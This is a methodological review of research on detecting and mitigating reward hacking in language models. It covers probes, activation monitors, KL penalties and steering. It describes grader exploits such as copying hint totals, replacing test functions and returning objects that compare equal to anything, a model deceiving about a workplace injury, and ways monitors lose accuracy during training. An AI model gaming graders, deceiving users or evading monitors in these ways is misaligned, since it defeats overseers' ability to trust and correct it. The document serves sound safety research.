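The persona prompts are only one possible cause of the gap of 0.26 in the medical environment. A probe trained on them may have learned to detect an instruction to flatter the user, but the persona data also covered different topics and showed a different kind of sycophancy. In the biography environment, the outside probe was trained on hallucinations rather than pairs of system messages, and its AUROC was still 0.24 lower than the inside probe's. A change of domain can therefore produce a gap of this size without persona prompts. The comparison is also rough because the inside and outside scores come from test sets of different sizes.

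Wong and colleagues could separate the two explanations by training a probe on persona prompts applied to medical questions from the environment. If its AUROC stayed near 0.65, the persona method would probably be the cause.

The inside probes may have their own confound. Wong and colleagues sampled their data from the original Qwen3-4B and from three models that had learned to hack. The original model almost never hacks in the coding environment, so nearly every hacked response came from a hacking model, while the clean responses came from both kinds of model. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the hacking models' style.

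A detector that only recognised whether a hacking model had written the response would have an AUROC of roughly 0.91, estimated from the published figures. The coding probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 40% of the test responses were hacks. The estimate assumes that the hacking models hacked in 79% of their responses, the rate reached in the earlier LeetCode runs. They would then have written all of the hacks but only about 18% of the clean responses.

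The actual probe scored 0.983, so under these assumptions it must detect something besides the source. But the source could account for most of its advantage over guessing. Testing the probe only on responses from the hacking models would remove the difference between original and hacking models. It is also unclear from the description which model's activations the probe used. If each model processed its own responses, the probe could detect differences in the weights as well as in the text.

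In the medical environment, the model can hack only if the patient's suggestion is wrong, so the prompt alone could explain the probe's score. The probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that 39% of the test responses were hacks. If half of the test responses were to prompts with wrong suggestions, as in training, then those prompts produced all of the hacked responses but only 19% of the clean ones. A detector that recognised wrong suggestions and ignored the response would have an AUROC of about 0.91, the same as the probe's.

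The probe may not work that way, because the researchers required the wrong suggestions to be plausible, and Qwen3-4B may not recognise many of them as wrong. But the score also does not establish that the probe detects sycophancy in the response.

The biography environment has the cleanest prompts, because the loophole adds no text to them. However, its hack label depends on detail as well as invention. A biography counts as a hack only if less than 20% of its claims check out and its detail score is above 0.70, which takes at least 11 claims. The original model averaged only four or five, so a detector that only counted claims might do well. The result is also imprecise, because the figures imply that the test set had only 34 hacks and 59 clean responses. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98.

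A probe that scored well before training could also work less well during it. The outside biography probe detected 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack. When Wong and colleagues used the inside coding probe as a penalty, the model did not learn to hack in any of the runs that repeated the three original training orders. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with new training orders, but the models' activations in those runs shifted away from it. For the same responses, the probe scored the trained model's activations 0.32 lower than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's score did not change in the repeated runs.

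### A hack that is visible in the answer

In the arithmetic experiment, the hack was so simple that reading the answer was better than a probe at detecting it. The experimenter gave Qwen2.5-0.5B expressions to evaluate and planted a flaw in the grader so that it also accepted the total obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept 55 as well as the correct answer, −5.

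At first the model never gave a hacked answer, so training had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as the answer from a previous attempt, added an example of copying such a hint, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0 to 1 and the share of correct answers fell from 0.64 to 0, as the model stopped doing arithmetic and copied the number from the prompt.

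The experimenter sampled responses from the trained checkpoint and trained logistic-regression probes to separate hacked from honest ones, with different prompts for training and testing. Simple baselines did almost as well:

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations averaged over the response | 0.998 |
| Activations on the first few response tokens | 0.996 |
| Activation at the last prompt token | 0.565 |
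| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability that the model assigned to its response | 0.91 |
| Activations, with shuffled training labels | 0.54 |

Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every hack. The size of the answer also indicates a hack, because adding all the numbers gives a larger total than subtracting some of them. The probe's direction could therefore represent large numbers, short answers without working, or copied text. The probe is accurate on this task, but this does not show that the model represents its behaviour as exploiting the grader.

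The score of 0.565 at the last prompt token is a useful control for a prompt confound. If the hacked and honest responses had come from clearly different kinds of prompt, a probe at that position would probably have separated them, so the high score on the response probably comes from the response itself.

The result doesn't establish the experimenter's further conclusion that the model decides to copy while generating the answer and does not represent the decision beforehand. By the end of training, the model copied the hint in nearly every response. If its activations at the end of every prompt represented a plan to copy, that representation would be the same for the hacked responses and the few honest ones, so a probe could not use it to tell them apart. Comparing activations on the same prompts before and after training would better test whether such a plan exists.

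In another run, the experimenter tried to produce a less visible hack by using a grader that required at least four lines of working but did not check whether they were correct. The model could have written plausible steps and then copied the hint. Instead, its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 and its hack rate stayed at or near zero, so the experiment could not test whether a probe would detect a disguised hack. The experiment used one very small model and one training run per condition, and a larger model might find such a hack.

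### When the label identifies the model

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained its monitor to distinguish two versions of a model, rather than hacked and clean responses. For each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B, it trained one adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a reward-hacking dataset, and another on Alpaca. The main text describes fine-tuning on these examples, which suggests supervised training, but an appendix names GRPO as the algorithm. If the training was supervised, the study provides no direct evidence about hacking learned through reinforcement.

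The monitor works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the activation at each token into a set of features, separately for each of the last four layers.
2. A logistic regression estimates the probability that these features came from the model trained on hacks.
3. The monitor averages the probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers.
4. It flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

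Both models answered the same prompts at test time, so differences in test prompts can't explain why their scores differed. But the training labels depend only on which model wrote the response, so even an honest response from the model trained on hacks counts as a positive example. In the additive model from earlier, this is a confound with $\Delta p = 1$, where $p$ marks the language model instead of the prompt.

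The researchers tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its average probability generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly for Qwen. We would expect this trend from a detector of hacking, but also from a detector of the dataset's style, because a model trained on more of the dataset probably writes more like it. The paper describes the result as a signal of "reward-hacking exposure", which fits both explanations.

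The comparison with individual responses is more relevant. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each response was a hack, and used the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, to measure how well the monitor agreed with those judgments. For the models trained only on hacks, F1 was 0.903 on Falcon, 0.961 on Llama and 0.784 on Qwen.

A monitor that flagged every response from these models could get the same scores. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would be the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If that share is $q$, then

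$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

A monitor that flagged every response would match the three reported scores if GPT-4o judged 82%, 92% and 64% of the responses to be hacks. The paper does not report these percentages, so readers cannot tell how much better the monitor did than flagging everything. An AUROC calculated within a single adapter, such as the one trained on 50% hacking examples, would show whether the monitor separates hacked from clean responses when they all come from the same model.

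The study also reports that asking for written reasoning raised the monitor's probability for some of the models trained on a small share of hacks, most clearly Llama and Falcon. This comparison changes both the prompt and the text that the monitor reads, which is the reasoning in one condition and the final answer in the other. The probability stayed low for the control models in both conditions, so asking for reasoning does not raise it in every model. The request could still affect the style of a model trained on hacks more than that of a control model.

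### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem of identifying the model, because one model wrote all the attempts in their detection data and they labelled each attempt separately. GPT-5.4 sorted each attempt into one of eight categories, using the problem, the original and final tests, the final code, and the results of running it. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on whether an attempt contained a shortcut in 95.9% of about 107,000 earlier cases. A human annotator, with help from a language model, agreed with the final labels in 97.0% of 305 cases.

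These checks suggest that the labels are reliable for the contents of the final files. The labels do not cover everything the model did, because it had up to three turns. An attempt that weakened a test in the first turn and restored it in the last would count as honest.

The labels may also favour the text baseline. GPT-5.4 received a structured comparison of the original and final tests, and most of the 22 simple code features come from the same comparison. This may help explain why the features did slightly better than the activation detector when the model could edit the tests. With read-only tests, there are no changes to compare, and the activation detector's AUROC was 0.024 higher than that of the full set of features (95% interval 0.012 to 0.038). The activations therefore contain some information about shortcuts in the solution that these features miss.

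The within-problem scores are the main reason to trust the results more than the others. However, attempts at the same problem may not always have had the same prompt. Some problems in the dataset have two versions with different visible tests. In one version, a test expects a deliberately wrong answer, so an honest solution fails. The prompt includes the test file, but Jiang and colleagues group attempts by the problem's name and statement. If a group contains both versions and the model cheats more often on the impossible one, the wrong test could help a detector predict cheating. Grouping attempts by test file as well would rule this out.

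The detector might also fail when the prompt doesn't encourage cheating, because the model might represent a permitted shortcut differently from an unpermitted one.

Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from the system message and collected 3,040 new attempts with editable tests. The model took a shortcut in 19.5% of them, compared with 16.3% under the original message, so the phrase did not cause the behaviour. The detector that averages the eight highest-scoring tokens had a within-problem AUROC of 0.978 without retraining. This evaluation is stronger than the one with read-only tests because it had 593 shortcuts to detect, spread over 141 problems, whereas removing the permission to edit tests left only 37.

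A fixed threshold was less reliable than the ranking. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest attempts in the original test set, the detector flagged 3.0% of honest attempts under the new message and caught 82% of the shortcuts. A developer would therefore need to recalibrate the threshold after changing the prompt, even if the detector still ranks attempts well.

None of these detection data came from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning, so the most relevant evidence comes from using the detectors during GRPO. Each training step used eight attempts at one problem. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing them, minus a penalty proportional to the detector's score. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions cheated. With the stronger penalties, about 1% to 5% did, and honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

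A detector that responded only to the problem could not have had this effect, because it would have given all eight attempts the same score, which would have cancelled out. The detector must therefore have responded to differences between the attempts, and it kept doing so as the model changed. But it may have responded to features such as hard-coded answers rather than to a more general representation of cheating.

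The weaker penalties may have worked poorly because they were too small, rather than because the detector failed. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests earns at least 0.5 even if the detector is certain about it, while an honest failure earns at most 0, so training can still favour cheating. At that weight, 81% of the passing solutions cheated.

The penalty experiment tests whether the score is useful for training, not whether the model uses the detected direction when it cheats. The detector that uses the eight highest-scoring tokens has one weight vector for its two layers, so researchers could remove that direction from the activations and measure whether the model takes fewer shortcuts. Comparing the result with the effect of removing a placebo direction of the same size would show whether any reduction was specific to hacking.

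## Is the prompt's representation itself part of what was learned?

A same-prompt contrast removes everything that the rollouts in a group share. This is useful when the shared part is a nuisance, such as the difficulty of the problem. But reinforcement training may also change how the model represents a prompt before it generates any tokens, and all the rollouts share that change. If this change is what makes the model hack, the contrast removes the main thing the model learned.

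The additive model shows how complete the loss is. Let $m = 0$ before training and $m = 1$ after it, and write the activation for rollout $i$ to prompt $j$ as

$$h_{ij}^{(m)} = a_j^{(m)} + b_{ij}\,v^{(m)} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $a_j$ is everything the rollouts in the group have in common. Training changes the model's reading of the prompt by $g_j = a_j^{(1)} - a_j^{(0)}$. The contrast after training gives $v^{(1)}$ plus noise, whatever $g_j$ is. It doesn't help to compute the contrast in two models and subtract one from the other, because the shared part has already cancelled within each group.

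In the LeetCode environment, hacking rose from less than 0.1% of responses to 79%. Suppose the whole rise came from the model learning to represent any prompt that mentions `run_tests()` as an invitation to replace the function, with random sampling determining which rollouts do so. Comparing hacked and non-hacked responses to the same prompt would still find a direction for what hacked responses contain, and that direction might make a good monitor, but it would not show why the hack rate rose.

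Training can change how the model represents the prompt, even though the reward depends only on the response. Each response token attends to the prompt's activations, and the same weights process both, so an update can make a hack more likely by changing what the model computes on the prompt.

### Holding the prompt's representation in place

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) tests this idea by restricting how much training changes the prompt's representation. At every prompt token, its method penalises the KL divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model. KL divergence measures how much the two differ and is zero when they agree. The penalty is added to the training loss and does not apply to response tokens.

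On three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes, this kept the hack rate under 3%, while ordinary training produced rates up to 100%. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved, and the researchers did not change the reward or the environment.

The penalty has to be a separate term in the loss, because a penalty in the GRPO reward that depended only on the prompt would cancel within each group.

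The low hack rates alone do not show that hacking begins in the prompt's representation. The same weights process the prompt and the response, so a penalty that holds the model's predictions on the prompt steady also limits how much its processing of responses can change. The penalty might simply keep the weights from approaching a hacking solution. It also constrains the prompt's representation only indirectly, since an activation can change in ways that affect later tokens without altering the prediction at its own position.

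Two further experiments in the same paper give more direct evidence about where the hack was learned. One compared steering on the prompt's activations with steering on the response's, and prompt steering gave the better trade-off between hack rate and accuracy throughout. This supports the prompt explanation, but steering on the response disturbs the model while it is writing code, so it may reduce accuracy more for reasons unrelated to where the hack was learned.

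The other experiment swapped prompt activations between models, so that one model processed the prompt and another wrote the response using the first model's activations. The swaps could both transfer hacking and reduce it. A reduction might only mean that foreign activations disrupt the second model. Disruption is unlikely to explain a transfer, because a hack is a specific behaviour that a disrupted model would be unlikely to produce. The transfer is the best evidence for the objection, since the swap changes how the prompt is represented but not the weights that write the response.

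### Steering while the model processes the prompt

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, reaches a similar conclusion about a coding model without changing the model's weights. Its tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. No honest solution can pass, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

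The thesis extracts a cheating direction from contrasting examples and subtracts it from the residual stream at several layers at once. It does this either only during prefill, when the model processes the prompt before writing, or throughout the sequence.

| Steering | Cheating rate, all 103 tasks | Legitimate solve rate, all 103 tasks | Cheating rate, high-cheating subset | Legitimate solve rate, high-cheating subset |
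|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% | | |
| Prefill only | 3.8% | 12.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Whole sequence | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 50% |

The thesis concludes that intervening during prefill is sufficient, and suggests that the model's commitment to cheat forms mainly at that stage. The percentages support these claims much less strongly than the thesis implies. On the full set, they correspond to about eight cheated tasks without steering, four with prefill steering and one with whole-sequence steering, and a fall from eight to four could easily be chance. The subset figures fit a group of only 16 tasks, in which case prefill steering beat whole-sequence steering by one task.

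Both kinds of steering also removed over 40% of the legitimate solutions, so cheating may have dropped partly because the model became worse at passing tests by any means. Prefill steering would affect the response even if no commitment existed at that stage, because every later token attends to the altered activations. The thesis does not compare a model before and after reinforcement training, so its result is evidence about where an intervention works but not about what training changed.

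### Little signal before the first word

If the prompt's representation determined whether the model would misbehave, a probe on the last prompt token should predict whether it does. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this for deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than most in this literature. The system message states a fact and gives the model a reason to hide it, without telling it to lie. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log. An unguarded press has injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. A judge model classified each answer as honest or deceptive.

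A probe on the response tokens separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.981. On the last prompt token, the AUROC was 0.604 and the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 53%. Luikham found accuracies almost as low at every other layer tested.

But directions from the last prompt token were usually better for steering. The table shows omission scores for the spontaneous scenarios. The omission score is the judge's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far the model withheld the truth. Without steering, the average score was 49.7.

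| Source of the direction | Omission score after subtracting it | Omission score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Response tokens | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| Six random directions | 44.7 to 59.9 | 37.1 to 51.7 |

These results show where a useful direction came from. They don't show that the cause of deception lies in the prompt tokens, because Luikham added each direction at every token, including those of the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, by contrast, tested where an intervention acts.

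A direction can steer well even if it classifies poorly. Perhaps scenarios that led to deception had slightly stronger incentives on average. The difference in means would then point towards a stronger incentive. Adding a large amount of it could change the model's behaviour, even if the natural variation between scenarios was too small or noisy to predict the outcome. More than one prompt feature may work this way. At layer 35, the last-token directions from the spontaneous scenarios and from scenarios with an instruction to deceive were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. Both sets of directions still reduced deception, though Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32 rather than layer 35.

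The low AUROC is evidence against a clear decision at the last prompt token that varies between scenarios. It is much weaker evidence against the objection, because every scenario contains a temptation. If the model represented all of them as situations that call for concealment, and sampling then determined whether it deceived, that shared state would drive the deception, but a probe comparing scenarios could not detect it. The AUROC of 0.565 at the last prompt token in the arithmetic experiment from *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* is inconclusive for the same reason.

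### When the prompt difference is the object of study

Researchers sometimes want the direction between two prompts. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* builds one for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one says that a script will check the answer and the other says that a human will evaluate it. The experimenters took the difference between the two prompts' layer 36 activations at the end of the prompt, then added the resulting vector at every token of new tasks.

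Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a person's death and to leak company secrets in simulated scenarios, and lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It also made answers on School of Reward Hacks favour the stated grading rule over general quality. Steering towards the human mostly had the opposite effects, but on ImpossibleBench it increased hacking, and the model usually gave the user a long explanation of what it had done and why.

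In the additive model, this study wants $u$, the vector for the prompt difference, so the difference between the prompts is not a confound. But the pairs can still differ in something other than the intended property. One commenter noticed that the script usually marked answers as right or wrong, while the human judged overall quality. The commenter therefore wrote four versions of 48 tasks, combining each evaluator with each criterion, and separated the two components. Steering with each gave these results, with the score for steering towards the human first in each cell:

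| Vector | School of Reward Hacks gap, strength 0.3 | TruthfulQA, strength 0.3 | Rate of lethal choices, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 5 / 32 | 0.881 / 0.796 | 0.54 / 0.88 |
| Evaluator only | 8 / 30 | 0.876 / 0.832 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Criterion only | 11 / 16 | 0.863 / 0.825 | 0.56 / 0.78 |
| Random | 17 / 14 | 0.853 / 0.857 | 0.66 / 0.72 |

The effect on reward hacking came mostly from the evaluator, and the effect on lethal choices came mostly from the criterion. Describing the original vector as "automated grading" would have hidden this difference. The lethal-choice scenario also needs to be steered at low strength, because at 0.3 even the random vector moved the rate to 0.54 in one direction and 0.36 in the other.

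The experimenters see their results as support for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning with automatic graders gives a model a separate, less aligned persona in contexts that resemble such training. The data come from a single checkpoint, so they do not show where the association came from. The model could have learned it before any reinforcement learning, from ordinary text that connects humans with warmth and scripts with mechanical rules. Running the same pairs through a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would test this.

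### A changed prompt and a changed reading

Two differences both involve the prompt's representation and call for opposite treatment:

$$\underbrace{a_A^{(1)} - a_B^{(1)}}_{\text{two prompts, one checkpoint}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{a_j^{(1)} - a_j^{(0)}}_{\text{one prompt, two checkpoints}}$$

When an experimenter compares activations on two different prompts, some of the difference comes from the prompts themselves. If the goal is to find a direction for hacking, this difference is a confound, and researchers should remove it. A difference that exists because training changed the model may be a finding. Inoculation prompting can produce both kinds. Activations with and without the inoculation text differ in any model, trained or not. But if the trained model represents that text differently from the starting model, training has changed how the model processes the instruction.

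To isolate a change in how the model represents the prompt, researchers can give the same prompt, token for token, to the loophole model $L$ and to a control model $C$ trained without the loophole, then subtract the control's activations from the loophole model's, $a_j^{L} - a_j^{C}$.

This comparison doesn't need responses, labels or mixed groups, so it works even for a checkpoint that never hacks or always hacks. As before, the control run removes changes that any training on these problems would cause.

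If the loophole comes with a phrase in the prompt, a prompt difference can help after all. Let $x^{+}$ be a prompt with the phrase and $x^{-}$ the same prompt without it. Then

$$[a^{L}(x^{+}) - a^{L}(x^{-})] - [a^{C}(x^{+}) - a^{C}(x^{-})]$$

measures how much more, or how differently, the loophole model responds to the phrase than the control model does. The control run should have the phrase in its prompts too, with the loophole closed in the grader. Otherwise, the result may only reflect that one model has seen the phrase thousands of times and the other has not.

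A difference in reading still needs a test of whether it causes hacking. Swapping prompt activations between the loophole and control models provides one. With invented hack rates, the result might be:

| Model that processes the prompt | Control model writes | Loophole model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 0% | 20% |
| Loophole model | 30% | 80% |

Here the loophole model's reading raises hacking by 30 points when the control model writes and by 60 points when the loophole model writes. Training changed both reading and writing, and the two changes reinforce each other. If the two rows were the same, the changed reading would have no effect on hacking, however large the change looked in the activations.

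Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come close to comparing one prompt across checkpoints. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems whose test program had three flaws, one of which let a solution return an object that compares as equal to anything. Every checkpoint received the same set of prompts, each containing a problem, a finished solution, and questions about whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. At step 200, judge models scored the answers on each of these three abilities. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations for high-scoring and low-scoring prompts at the last prompt token, and kept that direction fixed.

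These directions probably contain some prompt differences, because the prompts that scored high on explaining exploits are likely the ones that contain an exploit. These differences cannot explain a change over training, since the prompts never changed. The signals for correctness, acceptance by the tests and exploits appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, before sustained hacking began at about step 164. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

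The early signals may have little to do with the loophole. The model's success on the full tests was still rising until about step 100, and a model that is learning to program should also get better at judging whether a solution is correct and what a test would accept. A run with sound tests from the first step would show how much of the early rise in the signals comes from learning to program.

Beigi and colleagues changed the reward in copies of the model taken from step 180. When they rewarded only real solutions, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the share of hacked solutions on which the model showed all three abilities in its answers stayed at about 73%. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The model had evidently kept something that made hacking quick to relearn. But these copies had already learned to hack, so they cannot show what a model without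 the loophole would have learned by step 96.

The prompts also asked about finished solutions. A model could become better at recognising an exploit it is shown without representing a plain programming problem any differently. The objection to same-prompt contrasts concerns the plain problem, as the model receives it just before writing either a solution or a hack.
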